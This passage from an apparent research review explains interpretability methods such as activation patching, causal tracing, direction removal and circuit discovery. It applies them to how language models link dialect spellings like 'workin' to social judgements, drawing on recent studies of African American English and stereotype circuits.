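In an invented example, the score is 2.0 on the clean run, −1.0 on the corrupted run and 0.8 after patching. The patch restores (0.8 + 1.0) / (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.6, or 60%, of the effect. The shares restored by different components need not add up to 100%, because a component in a late layer can pass on the effects of earlier ones.

Researchers can also copy in the opposite direction, from the "workin" run into the "working" run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying clean values into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the original behaviour, while copying corrupted values into the clean run tests whether the clean values were necessary to maintain it.

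The two tests can give different results. For example, "workin" might activate one signal for non-standard spelling and another for haste, either of which is enough to lower the carefulness rating. Restoring only one signal to its value from the "working" run would not change the rating, because the other would still keep it low, so a researcher who ran only this test would miss both signals. Copying either signal into the "working" run would lower the rating.

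Models can also compensate for a disrupted component. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads that become active when another head stops working, and mention one study where these backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. A component can therefore matter more in normal use than its patching result suggests.

Patching finds only components that process the two prompts differently. If one part of the model turned any impression of carefulness into a number, it would work the same way for "working" and "workin", so patching would miss it even though the rating depends on it. The choice of prompts therefore limits what patching can find, and comparing a pair of variants gives a narrower answer than comparing a pair of tweets in two varieties.

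Spelling pairs can also be hard to patch because the two prompts usually need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other, and "workin" may take two tokens where "working" takes one. Researchers can choose pairs with equal numbers of tokens or patch only the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Patching only the last position shows when information about the spelling has reached the end of the prompt, but not how it got there.

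*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) asks models how much they agree with a statement and with reworded versions of it, then patches activations from the run on the original statement into the run on each reworded version. The same design would suit ratings of carefulness or formality.

### Corrupting and restoring

*Causal tracing* is a variant of patching that needs only one prompt. Researchers add random noise to the initial vectors of the important tokens, which disrupts the model's answer. They then restore the original hidden state at one layer and position at a time to see where this brings the answer back. Some researchers use "causal tracing" for activation patching in general, but here it means only this procedure.

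Adding noise is convenient, but it turns a word into a vector that matches no word. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapping in a similar word, for instance by replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum in a question about cities. In GPT-2 XL, the highest effects among the MLP layers were two to five times larger with noise, and a clear peak around layer 16 almost vanished when they swapped words instead. In another task, noise made a normally helpful attention head appear harmful. Zhang and Nanda do not dismiss all results from noise, but they recommend swapping words because this keeps the input similar to text the model would normally process.

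### Removing a direction

Steering adds a direction to the hidden states. *Direction removal* takes away whatever the hidden states already contain along that direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses the formula

h′ = h − [(h − μ) · d] d

where d is a direction of length 1 and μ is an average hidden state. If d is (1, 0), μ is (1, 1) and h is (3, 2), the result is (1, 2). The first entry returns to its average value and the second stays the same. Some researchers leave out μ and set the component to zero, which may be an unusual value for the model.

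Adding a direction shows that the model can respond to it. Removing the direction tests whether the model relied on it for the original answer, which is closer to the question of why "workin" lowers a rating. Both tests need a control, so *Steering the Language Axis* repeats its steering with random directions, scaled to change the hidden state by the same amount.

### Models that switch to Standard American English

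*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* combines tracing and steering to study which dialect a model uses when it continues a text. Its corpus, REAL-AAE, contains 17,479 triplets, each made up of a tweet in African American English, a translation into Standard American English by Gemini 3 Flash, and a translation of that version back into African American English. Comparing the tweet with the back-translation shows how much of a model's reaction comes from translation errors.

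The researchers divided each text into a context and a continuation and tested six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. For a context x in African American English, they calculated

b = log P(y_A | x) − log P(y_S | x)

where y_A is the continuation in African American English and y_S the one in Standard American English. A negative b means that the model finds the switch to Standard American English more likely. They combined b with the same measure for contexts in Standard American English, which gave an overall score for how strongly a model prefers the standard variety.

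The standard continuations were more predictable for all six models, even after a context in African American English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes," for instance, "I'm going to stay in my room" was more predictable than "Imma stay in my room" for five of the six. This may be partly because spellings such as "Imma" are rare in any text.

In all six models, the preference was strongest for texts with syntactic features of African American English, especially negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". It was weaker for the group of features that includes habitual "be", the feature that evoked the strongest racial stereotype in Hofmann and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models and measures, but the contrast suggests that a feature's effect on what a model writes may not reliably predict its effect on how a model judges a writer. The ranking also compares different sentences,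 not the same sentence with and without each feature, so other differences between the sentences may contribute.

### How tracing set the steering

To decide where to steer, the researchers added noise to the vectors of tokens that mark African American English in 1,200 sentences. They then restored the original hidden states layer by layer and calculated

R = b(corrupted) − b(restored)

A negative R means that restoring the layer made the model more likely to continue in African American English. They chose the four layers with the most negative average R and gave each a weight:

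w = −R / (the sum of −R over the four layers)

If the four values were −0.4, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, the weights would be 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Steering then changed the hidden state of every token in these layers to

h′ = h + β w v

where v is the layer's difference-of-means direction, computed from 7,000 pairs of texts and scaled to length 1, and β is the overall strength. The researchers chose a β between 0.6 and 1.0 for each model.

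Restoring the selected layers brings back information about African American English and makes the model more likely to continue in that dialect. The layers therefore carry the cue that favours African American English, but the preference for the standard variety could arise elsewhere. So the procedure does not fully support the study's description of these layers as the place where the model computes its bias. The tracing also uses noise with a standard deviation three times that of the original vectors, so Zhang and Nanda's warning applies.

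### Gains and side effects

Steering weakened the preference for Standard American English in all six models. In the table, a lower preference score and a higher share of matching continuations are better. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and perplexity on Standard American English text should stay close to its original value.

| Model | Preference for the standard variety | African American English continuation chosen after matching context | Perplexity of Standard American English |
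|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 60.6 → 48.2 | 39.3% → 58.3% | 26.7 → 27.9 |
| Phi-3 | 70.8 → 60.3 | 32.6% → 56.9% | 20.6 → 24.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 57.3 → 49.7 | 29.5% → 50.1% | 23.3 → 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 68.9 → 60.8 | 43.8% → 66.2% | 28.1 → 28.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 89.3 → 82.9 | 42.9% → 61.0% | 56.3 → 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.9 → 27.6 | 41.3% → 65.4% | 15.5 → 15.7 |

The preference score is the more reliable of the two measures of bias because the multiple-choice results depend heavily on where the researchers cut the text. Without steering, Phi-4 chose the African American English continuation in 40.1% of cases with the original cut and 60.1% when they cut at the midpoint.

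Steering made Standard American English noticeably less predictable only for Phi-3, whose perplexity rose by 19.4%. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. Stronger steering did more damage. At β = 1.0, Phi-4 chose the matching continuation after a standard context only 68.1% of the time, compared with 89.1% without steering, and Phi-3 declined similarly.

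Three native speakers of African American English also compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 tweets without knowing which were which. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the unsteered version in 9.8%. They also found the dialect exaggerated less often in the steered versions (5.1%) than in the unsteered ones (35.2%).

Steering's advantage over prompting depends on the prompt. The study's headline claim is that steering reduces bias 5 to 20 times as much as prompting does. On the preference score, this roughly holds when the prompt is a simple instruction to treat the dialects as equivalent. A prompt with four worked examples reduced the score much more, so steering's reduction was only 1.2 to 5.3 times as large.

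Steering four randomly chosen layers achieved 30% to 70% of the reduction in the preference score that steering the traced layers did, depending on the model. Steering therefore seems to lower the score in many parts of the network. The traced layers worked best in every model, but they had tailored weights while the random layers had equal ones, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the choice of layers.

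These measures cover the dialect in which a model continues a text, not the traits it associates with the writer. A steered model might write "Imma stay in my room" and still link the phrase to laziness. The link might even be stronger, since steering makes the hidden states more similar to those for African American English. The study did find that steering made the models' judgements of a tweet's sentiment more consistent between its two versions, but calling a tweet negative is different from calling its author unintelligent. Running matched guise probing on the steered models would show whether the stereotypes also change.

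### Film recommendations and indirect cues

A 2026 study examined implicit personalisation, in which a model adapts its answers to an identity that the user has only hinted at. The researchers generated pairs of conversations with the same structure. One conversation in each pair contained cues to the user's race, gender or age, the other was neutral, and both ended with a request for film recommendations. They tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

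The researchers first used activation patching to find the layers that mattered. They copied the last token's hidden state from the cued conversation into the neutral one and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved towards those of the cued run. In the ten layers with the strongest effect, they then measured how much the cued and neutral hidden states differed.

This difference correlated with how much the recommendations changed. In Llama 3 8B, across 50 pairs of conversations, the correlation was 0.87 for Asian cues and 0.82 for Black cues, but only 0.19 for adolescent cues. We would expect some correlation because the model computes its answer from these states and the researchers chose layers that affected the answer. We also can't tell from the size of a difference what it represents.

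The researchers next combined two cues, such as race and gender. The resulting difference in the model's activations was partly a sum of the differences from each cue alone. In Llama's conversations with race and gender cues, the best fit used 0.84 of the race difference and 0.80 of the gender difference. The recommendations changed less than this might suggest, shifting 28% to 38% less than the sum of the shifts from each cue alone in the three models tested.

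This shortfall doesn't prove that the model suppresses one of the cues. Each answer contained five films, so a film that reflected one cue could take the place of a film that reflected the other. The study also measured the shift as a distance in meaning, and distances need not add up. Someone who walks 3 kilometres east and then 4 kilometres north ends up 5 kilometres from the start, which is 29% less than the 7 kilometres walked.

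### Removing the cues

To test whether the model relied on the internal differences, the researchers averaged them into one direction v for each attribute and removed it:

h′ = h − α (v · h) v

An α of 1 removes the hidden state's component along v exactly. The researchers also used values up to 5. Values above 1 reverse the component's direction, so an α of 5 turns a component c into −4c, which is four times as large and points the opposite way.

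The results depended on how strongly the attribute's direction was removed. GPT-4o had labelled each film by the group it is culturally associated with. At the best strength for each of 18 combinations of model, cue pair and removed attribute, the share of films associated with the removed attribute fell significantly in seven. In three of those seven, films linked to the other attribute were unaffected. The clearest case was Mistral, where removing the gender direction with an α of 5 lowered the share of gender-associated films by 16.9 percentage points and left race-associated films almost unchanged. With exact removal, Mistral's drop was 0.9 points, and none of the three selective effects was statistically significant.

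The best evidence that a model's output depends on the race direction comes from Qwen3-8B. When its conversations contained cues to race and age, exactly removing the race direction lowered the share of race-associated films by about 6 points, while a random change of the same size raised it by 0.9 points. At the strength that reduced race-associated films most, by 13.0 points, the intervention also reduced age-associated films by 10.4 points, so race and age cues may share part of their representation in this model.

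The study cannot show which part of a cue caused the change, because the cues mix slang with cultural references. If a user mentions anime, a model can recommend a Studio Ghibli film based on the topic alone, without guessing the user's race. The researchers accept this limit and do not claim that the models infer who the user is. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) adds a reason for caution. In its conversations, which came from real people, models struggled to infer users' demographic groups at all, and some topics shifted advice in unexpected ways. For example, discussing pets made models more likely to recommend seeing a doctor.

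A useful version of this experiment for language varieties would hold the topic fixed. A user could ask for the same kind of films, for the same reasons, in African American English and in Standard American English. If the recommendations still differed, removing the activation direction that separates the two versions would test whether the model relied on the variety.

### Unnatural hidden states

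Any intervention can put a model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show why this is hard to avoid. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius r around the origin, and two of them are (r, 0) and (0, r). Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from the origin. Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods produce unnatural states in practice, including patching along a difference of means and replacing hidden states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction.

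An unnatural state is harmless if its unusual part doesn't affect the later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary text leaves inactive. The risk is greatest when the output changes as the researchers predicted. For example, adding an "informal" direction to the model's activations on a neutral tweet might lower the tweet's carefulness rating through a pathway that "workin" never uses. The experiment would then appear to confirm an explanation that is wrong for real spellings.

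Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave models mortgage applications that differed only in names associated with race. The decisions showed no bias, but the models' hidden states differed between the groups. Steering along this difference changed decisions, though mostly in one demographic direction. The models therefore contained an association that could change their decisions, but steering alone could not show that it did so in ordinary applications.

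Researchers can check how far an intervention moves the hidden states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared the changes caused by its interventions with the natural variation between 3,000 trials. It also patched two neighbouring token positions in Gemma 3 whose states before patching were equally close to the clean ones (cosine similarity 0.999). Patching one restored 24.3% of the effect on the model's stated confidence, and patching the other restored none. If general disruption had caused the effect, both positions should have shown it.

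By this standard, exact removal in the film study is more convincing than stronger intervention. After exact removal, the recommendations overlapped with the originals by 76–89%. With the stronger intervention (α = 5), the overlap fell to 39–59%, so it had changed much more than just the cue.

### What else a direction carries

Even when the hidden states stay natural, a direction can represent more than the attribute it is named after. A difference of means includes everything that consistently differs between the two sets of texts. One tweet in REAL-AAE begins "My Fone Kno Me So Well", with every word capitalised. For another tweet, the translation replaces a vulgar term with "nonsense". A direction computed from such pairs can represent unusual spelling, capitalisation and vulgarity along with the grammar of African American English, and steering with it adds all of them.

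Random directions are a weak control for testing whether an effect came from dialect or from informality. A random direction in a large space is nearly perpendicular to any direction the model uses, so changing activations along it will often do little. This control can rule out disruption caused by the size of the change alone. To separate dialect from informality, researchers would need to compare the effect with those of directions for related properties, such as typos, profanity or Appalachian English, scaled to the same size.

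The same ambiguity affects claims about social groups. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) used GPT-4 to rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One style had more hedges, tag questions, expressive adjectives and words like "we", features that earlier research found to be more common in women's language. Across four models, requests in this style tended to get plainer and less formal replies. Adding a man's or a woman's name had no such effect.

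Van Koevering and Field found that Llama 3.2 3B encoded names and language style in nearly the same places, and that the style information appeared in early layers. They suggest that models may treat style as a proxy for gender. The lack of an effect from names counts against this explanation, because if a shared representation of gender had changed the replies, names should have changed them too. The models may instead respond to tentative or collaborative wording, regardless of the writer's inferred gender. The evidence is indirect because most of the detailed tests of the replies used GPT-4, while the internal analysis used Llama.

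Removing directions could help separate these explanations. Researchers could compute a gender direction from names alone, remove it while the model reads the two styles of request, and check whether the replies become more similar. They could then repeat this with a hedging direction computed from texts that never mention gender. If only removing the hedging direction made the replies more similar, the model would be reacting to the style itself. Researchers could use the same test to study the racial stereotypes in Hofmann and colleagues' study, with one direction for race and one for dialect.

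## Circuits between a language variant and a social judgement

Removing a direction can show that a rating depends on some property of the text, but not which parts of the model detect that property, carry it to the end of the prompt and turn it into a rating. To explain those steps, researchers propose a *circuit*, a set of model components and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour.

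The components are usually attention heads and MLPs. An *edge* joins two of them when what the earlier one adds to the residual stream can be part of the later one's input. Even GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers, has 32,491 edges by one common way of counting.

A list of important layers doesn't show how the layers are connected. Suppose patching shows that layers 3, 12 and 25 all matter for the carefulness rating of "workin". An MLP in layer 3 might detect the missing g, a head in layer 12 might copy that information to the end of the prompt, and an MLP in layer 25 might lower the rating. Or each layer might lower the rating a little on its own. Cutting the edge between layers 3 and 12 distinguishes these cases, because it removes the whole penalty if the layers form a chain and changes nothing if they work separately.

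### Estimating thousands of patches at once

Activation patching needs a new run of the model for every component or edge, which makes it slow for a search through tens of thousands of edges. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together from gradients. A gradient measures how quickly the output would change if an internal value changed slightly. For a component with activation a, the estimate is

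effect ≈ ∇ₐm · (a_clean − a_corr)

Here m is the output score, such as the logit of "careful" minus the logit of "careless". The two activations come from the clean run ("working") and the corrupted run ("workin"), and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. In an invented example with two-number activations, the runs differ by (0.5, −0.2) and the gradient is (2, 1), so the estimated effect of patching is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8.

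*Edge attribution patching* applies the same idea to the edge from component u to component v:

score(u → v) = |∇ᵥm · (a_u,clean − a_u,corr)|

The difference is now in u's output, while the gradient covers only the effect that passes through v's input. The absolute value ranks edges by importance but doesn't show whether an edge raises or lowers the score. The method can score every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*).

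The method is fast because it assumes that the output changes linearly with each activation. This assumption can be badly wrong when the two activations are far apart, so a popular variant averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Researchers still have to actually patch the highest-scoring edges to check the estimates.

### What a circuit has to pass

A ranked list of edges becomes a credible circuit only if it survives further tests. The most basic is *sufficiency*. Researchers let the circuit's edges respond to the prompt, hold all the others at their values from the corrupted run, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Wu and colleagues use the standard formula for this, called faithfulness, which applies the restored share from activation patching to a whole circuit:

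Φ = [M_C(x₁) − M_C(x₀)] / [M(x₁) − M(x₀)]

M is the full model's output score, M_C is the score when only the circuit responds, x₁ is the clean prompt, and x₀ is the corrupted prompt. Φ is 1 when the circuit reproduces the whole effect.

To test *necessity*, researchers instead corrupt the circuit's edges and leave the rest of the model intact, which should make the behaviour disappear. The circuit should also be small, since the entire model would pass both tests, and it should outperform random sets of edges of the same size. It should also work on prompts that weren't used to find it.

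Circuits for simple tasks can do well on these tests. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a word from earlier in a sequence. In the four largest of their five models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on new sequences. In the largest model, the circuits used an average of 2.8% of the edges. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases.

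A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which edges researchers keep when scoring it. Many keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can inflate accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

### Readable stereotypes that barely affect the output

The nearest evidence on social judgements is about stereotypes of groups named in the prompt. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) compared where in a model a stereotype is easiest to read with where it most affects the answer. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, covering six categories such as age and disability. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather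 try to book a cab by phone, and the model must say who was uncomfortable with the phone. Some versions include evidence that it was the grandson.

The researchers added either the correct or the stereotyped answer to each question and trained probes to tell the two apart. In Llama, the probes did best at layer 15 of 32, with an average score of 0.845, where guessing gives about 0.5. Attribution patching gave the largest effects at the final layer in all three models. The layer where the probes did best came before the final layer by 53% of the model's depth in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen.

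These distances are less informative than they look because the method itself partly causes the late peak. The final hidden state determines the answer, so replacing it with the clean version will restore the clean answer. The two measurements also used different contrasts, since the probes compared two answers already in the text, while the main patching experiment compared questions with and without evidence. The results support measuring encoding and use separately, but they don't show where a stereotype starts to influence the model.

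Tumurchuluun and colleagues also switched off sparse features one at a time. Of 139 labelled features in Llama, 123 matched the social category they had been selected for. Yet removing a feature could increase or decrease bias. For disability, removing a feature made Llama more biased on average (+0.280) and Gemma less biased (−0.090). No feature had a consistent effect across social categories, so understanding a mechanism behind age stereotypes may do little to explain the stereotypes that a dialect evokes.

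A search for individual neurons and heads showed an even clearer gap between detecting a stereotype and changing the output. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) used sentences that complete a statement about a group with a stereotype, its opposite or an irrelevant word. Some neurons in GPT-2 Small had activations up to 700,000 times as high for the stereotype, but a ratio can become that large simply because its denominator is close to zero. Switching off the most selective units one by one reduced the likelihood of the stereotype by an average of 0.01% to 0.03%, and 41% to 51% of the removals made it more likely.

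D'Souza then trained classifiers on the outputs of attention heads. They distinguished stereotyped from anti-stereotyped sentences with 73% accuracy in GPT-2 Small and 80% in Llama 3.2 1B. Removing about 5% of the neurons lowered the classifiers' accuracy to chance, but silencing the most influential neurons in the language models themselves had almost no effect. GPT-2 Small preferred the stereotyped sentence in 55.97% of cases before the change and 55.85% after, and Llama in 58.22% before and 57.68% after, where 50% would mean no preference.

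D'Souza's explanation is that many neurons redundantly carry the stereotype, so the rest make up for the missing ones. A simpler possibility is that the classifiers relied mostly on which words the sentences contained, since a classifier that used only GPT-2's initial token vectors, before any layer had processed them, also reached 73%. In that case, the neurons the classifiers depended on would have had no special role in the model's preference.

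### Edges for "us" and "them"

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) came closer to a circuit for a social judgement in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*. They studied whether models continue sentences about "us" more positively than sentences about "them". Their 660 prompts named 165 identities in four sentence patterns, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". The output score was

L = (1/m) Σᵢ (P₊ − P₋)

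where m is the number of prompts, and P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of positive and negative words among the model's top predictions for the next word. For the corrupted prompts, the researchers replaced the identity with "abc" or changed "we" to "they". They then ranked the edges of four models with edge attribution patching.

The highest-ranked edges lay mostly in the middle and late layers. They peaked around layers 8 and 9 of 12 in GPT-2 Small and around layer 20 of 32 in Llama-2 7B. The table shows the edges' results on versions of the sufficiency and necessity tests. The second column is calculated from the published scores. For example, GPT-2 Small's score for "we" prompts was 0.277, and keeping only 30 edges changed it by 0.168, which leaves 39% of the score if the change was a decrease.

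| Model | Score kept by the top 30 edges ("we" prompts) | Bias removed by patching the top 1% of edges | Bias removed by patching a random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 39% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | 14% | 14.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 19% | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3 8B | 36% | 35.6% | 9.9% |

Thirty edges out of tens or hundreds of thousands preserve a surprising amount of the behaviour, and the selected edges clearly matter more than random ones. But they are far from a full circuit, because keeping only these edges loses most of the behaviour, and patching even the top 1% of edges leaves most of the bias in place.

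Patching also damaged the models' general abilities, so Prama and colleagues describe the bias as entangled with ordinary language processing. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) had earlier examined the overlap between edges for gender and demographic bias and those for other language tasks. The damage in the newer study is weak evidence that bias edges are especially entangled, because patching random edges did just as much damage. In Llama-2, accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning fell by 64.2% when the researchers patched the top 1% of bias edges and by 65.6% when they patched random ones.

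The edges were also unstable. After further training on the works of Shakespeare, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its 300 top edges for "we" prompts, while Llama-2 kept 2%. Training to reduce bias left 98% of GPT-2 Small's edges in place and none of Llama-3's. However, 84% of Llama-3's edges remained when the researchers ranked them on "we" and "they" prompts together. These differences could reflect noise in the rankings as much as a change in the mechanism.

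All of these prompts name a group outright, whereas a circuit that starts from "workin" might reach the group only halfway through. As of December 2026, no published circuit appears to cover the whole route from a language variant or variety to a social judgement. The closest work on dialect, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, finds a direction and a set of influential layers, but no edges, and it measures which dialect a model continues in rather than a social judgement. Hofmann and colleagues documented dialect stereotypes that such a circuit would need to explain, but their evidence comes only from model outputs.

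### How far to trust a circuit map

Even a circuit for "workin" that passed the basic tests might depend on how researchers looked for it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) searched for the circuit a Llama model uses to compare numbers. When the search averaged its scores differently and patched in different values, the overlap with a typical circuit (the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either) fell to 0.086.

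The wording of prompts can matter just as much. Wu and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small and found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits shared almost no edges. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in endless ways. A circuit found using "We're workin on it" might therefore not apply to "Been workin all day", even if the model penalises both.

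Results are more consistent when only the sample changes. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) repeated its search with different random seeds on four standard tasks and found typical overlaps of 0.53 to 0.83 between the resulting circuits, at least 45 times the overlap expected by chance. These are narrow tasks with a clear right answer, such as continuing a repeated pattern, while a judgement of carefulness is much less well defined.

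Two circuits can share few edges and still implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted separate circuits for copying common and rare words. The circuits for rare words contained different edges and, in four of the five models, were larger. But edges that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band improved copying in the other bands 81% to 97% as much as in their own. Only 1% to 2% of these edges reappeared when the researchers repeated the search. The same tests did detect the difference in small models that the researchers trained to use two distinct rules.

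This applies directly to research on spelling, because "workin" is much rarer than "working". A search might return different edges for the two words only because they differ in frequency. To rule this out, researchers would have to test each circuit on the other word and repeat the comparison with a verb that is rare but conventionally spelled. They also couldn't assume that circuits with different edges always do the same thing. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, but that defensible changes to the analysis altered both which edges they contained and what they did.

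One response is to avoid contrasting clean and corrupted prompts. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M five paraphrases of each prompt, averaged the gradients with respect to the models' weights, and looked for patterns that many prompts shared. This ranked attention heads about as well as edge attribution patching did across twelve tasks, including one on gender bias. The method would need adapting for social meaning. Paraphrases would have to keep "workin", since changing it could change what is being studied. Without a comparison to "working", the search would find the parts that rate carefulness in general, not those that respond to the missing g.

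Directions seem more stable than edges. *CircuitSteer* (2026) ran its search twice on Gemma-2-2B with different examples. The edges overlapped by 0.58 to 0.77, but the steering directions built from the two circuits had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. It therefore makes sense to test broad explanations with directions before mapping edges.

### Three routes from "workin" to "careless"

In the *group route*, the model infers from "workin" that the writer is young, working-class or less educated, and then applies what it associates with such people. There is separate evidence for each step. *DAIQ* (2025) shows that models infer demographic attributes from a question alone, and *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* treats the ability to infer an author's attributes from text as well established. Models also reproduce stereotypes about named groups. Nobody has shown that a spelling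 triggers the inference about the writer and that this inference then activates the stereotypes.

Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 produced far more positive adjectives for the label "Black" than for African American English. This counts against a simple version of the group route, in which the dialect activates the same representation as the label, because the adjectives should then have been similar. However, training could have taught the model to respond politely to the label without changing the underlying stereotype.

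On the *error route*, the model treats "workin" as non-standard or mistaken and lowers the rating for that reason, whoever wrote it. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identifies possible components of this route. In Gemma 2 9B, a head in layer 5 seems to use the surrounding meaning to repair typos. A head in layer 2 also reacts to typos, but only because they disrupt its normal tracking of sentence boundaries. The paper's method can't automatically distinguish these two kinds of head. Removing "typo neurons" also harms the processing of clean text. In one comparison, accuracy on clean text was 0.91 after removing random neurons and 0.73 after removing typo neurons. On text with typos, it was 0.61 and 0.46, respectively. People and GPT-5 both respond differently to typos than to spellings such as "2morrow", so a general error signal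 can't be the whole explanation.

In the *direct route*, the model links a variant to a judgement without going through a group or an error. It might have learned that dropped g's, or just the word "workin", go with carelessness, just as it learns which adjectives go with which nouns.

These routes can also combine. The model might first register a non-standard spelling and infer from it that the writer is young. Or the two signals might operate side by side. Removing a direction for the group, a direction for error, or both at once should give different results in each case:

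| How "workin" lowers the rating | Remove group | Remove error | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group route only | Penalty disappears | No change | Penalty disappears |
| Error route only | No change | Penalty disappears | Penalty disappears |
| Error signal leads to a group inference | Penalty disappears | Penalty disappears | Penalty disappears |
| Both routes, effects add up | Penalty shrinks | Penalty shrinks | Penalty disappears |
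| Both routes, either is enough | No change | No change | Penalty disappears |
| Direct route only | No change | No change | No change |

### An experiment to separate them

The test could start with "We're working on it" and "We're workin on it", in separate prompts so that the model can't compare them. Let R be the carefulness rating, or the logit of "careful" minus the logit of "careless". The penalty for the dropped g, and the share of it that depends on a direction d, are

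P = R(working) − R(workin)

S_d = 1 − P_d / P

where P_d is the penalty after removing d from the hidden states in both runs. If the penalty were 30 points and fell to 9 without the error direction, S_d would be 0.7. Removing d from both runs matters because the intervention may shift all ratings, including those for "working". The model must also show a clear penalty to begin with. Wu and colleagues found that ratios of this kind become extreme when the effect in the denominator is close to zero.

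Researchers should not compute the group directions or the error direction from texts with dropped g's, because removing a direction computed that way could erase the cue itself, and the penalty would then disappear whichever route the model used. They could instead compute the group directions from conventionally spelled sentences that state a writer's age, class, education or region. They should remove all the group directions together, because a model that could no longer use age might still use education. For the error direction, they could compare typos such as "certianly" with the correct spellings.

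The group and error directions will probably overlap. If g and e are the two directions, each of length 1, the part of e that is independent of g is

e′ = e − (e · g) g

Removing e′ tests for an effect of error that the group direction can't account for, and swapping e and g gives the reverse test. If only the part e and g share affects the judgement, the experiment can't distinguish the two routes.

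The direct route is also difficult to test, because it predicts that the penalty will not change, and a failed intervention would give the same result. The researchers would therefore need to show that each removal works. Removing the group directions should stop the model from guessing a lower age for the writer of "workin", and removing the error direction should stop it from reporting a mistake in "certianly". If both checks succeed and the penalty remains, the direct route becomes more plausible, although the model might still be using a group that the researchers did not include.

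Positive evidence could come from copying a signal instead of removing it. Researchers would run the model on "working" and change its hidden state along one direction only, to the value it has for "workin":

h′ = h_working + [(h_workin − h_working) · d] d

If copying the signal along d lowers the rating as much as the real spelling does, that signal is enough to produce the penalty. To test the direct route, researchers could choose a d that represents dropped g's in other words, such as "doin" and "talkin", and remove any overlap with the group and error directions. A lower rating would then suggest that the model links dropped g's to carelessness without using either of those directions. If "workin" lowered the rating but this direction didn't, the model might have learned something about that particular word. The simplest place to copy the signal is again the end of the prompt, where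 the two runs line up.

Showing that the model infers a writer's social group from a detected error would require a further experiment. Researchers could remove the error direction in the early layers and measure the group signal in later ones. If the model no longer represented the writer of "workin" as younger, its inference about age would depend on first registering the spelling as non-standard.

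Mapping the edges would be worthwhile only then. Edge attribution patching on the same pair could identify the components that write along the successful direction and the heads that carry the signal to the rating. The circuit should explain the penalty for other dropped g's in sentences with different wording, and it should have little effect on the rare but conventional verb. Testing it on "certianly" would be especially useful, because if removing the error direction eliminated the penalty for the typo but only part of the penalty for "workin", the model would be penalizing the two writers through different mechanisms.

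## Frequency and co-occurrence in the training text

However a model links "workin" to "careless" internally, it must have learned to do so from text. Frequency is an obvious possible cause, and Nguyen and Rosseel named it as one factor that might shape what models learn about spelling. But researchers use "frequency" for several quantities, which can lead to opposite predictions about the same word.

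### Four meanings of frequency

At least four quantities matter for a variant such as "workin":

- how often it occurs
- how often it occurs near signs of a social attribute, such as youth
- how strongly it predicts that attribute
- how often people comment on the variant itself, as when someone complains that dropped g's sound lazy

An invented example shows how far they can diverge.

| | "working" | "workin" |
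|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Occurrences near signs of a young writer | 1,000 | 50 |
| Share of occurrences near such signs | 1% | 5% |

"Working" appears near signs of youth 20 times as often as "workin" does, simply because it is so common. Yet "workin" predicts youth five times as well. The usual measure of predictive strength is *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which compares how often a variant v and an attribute a occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

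PMI(v, a) = log₂ [ P(v, a) / (P(v) P(a)) ] = log₂ [ P(a | v) / P(a) ]

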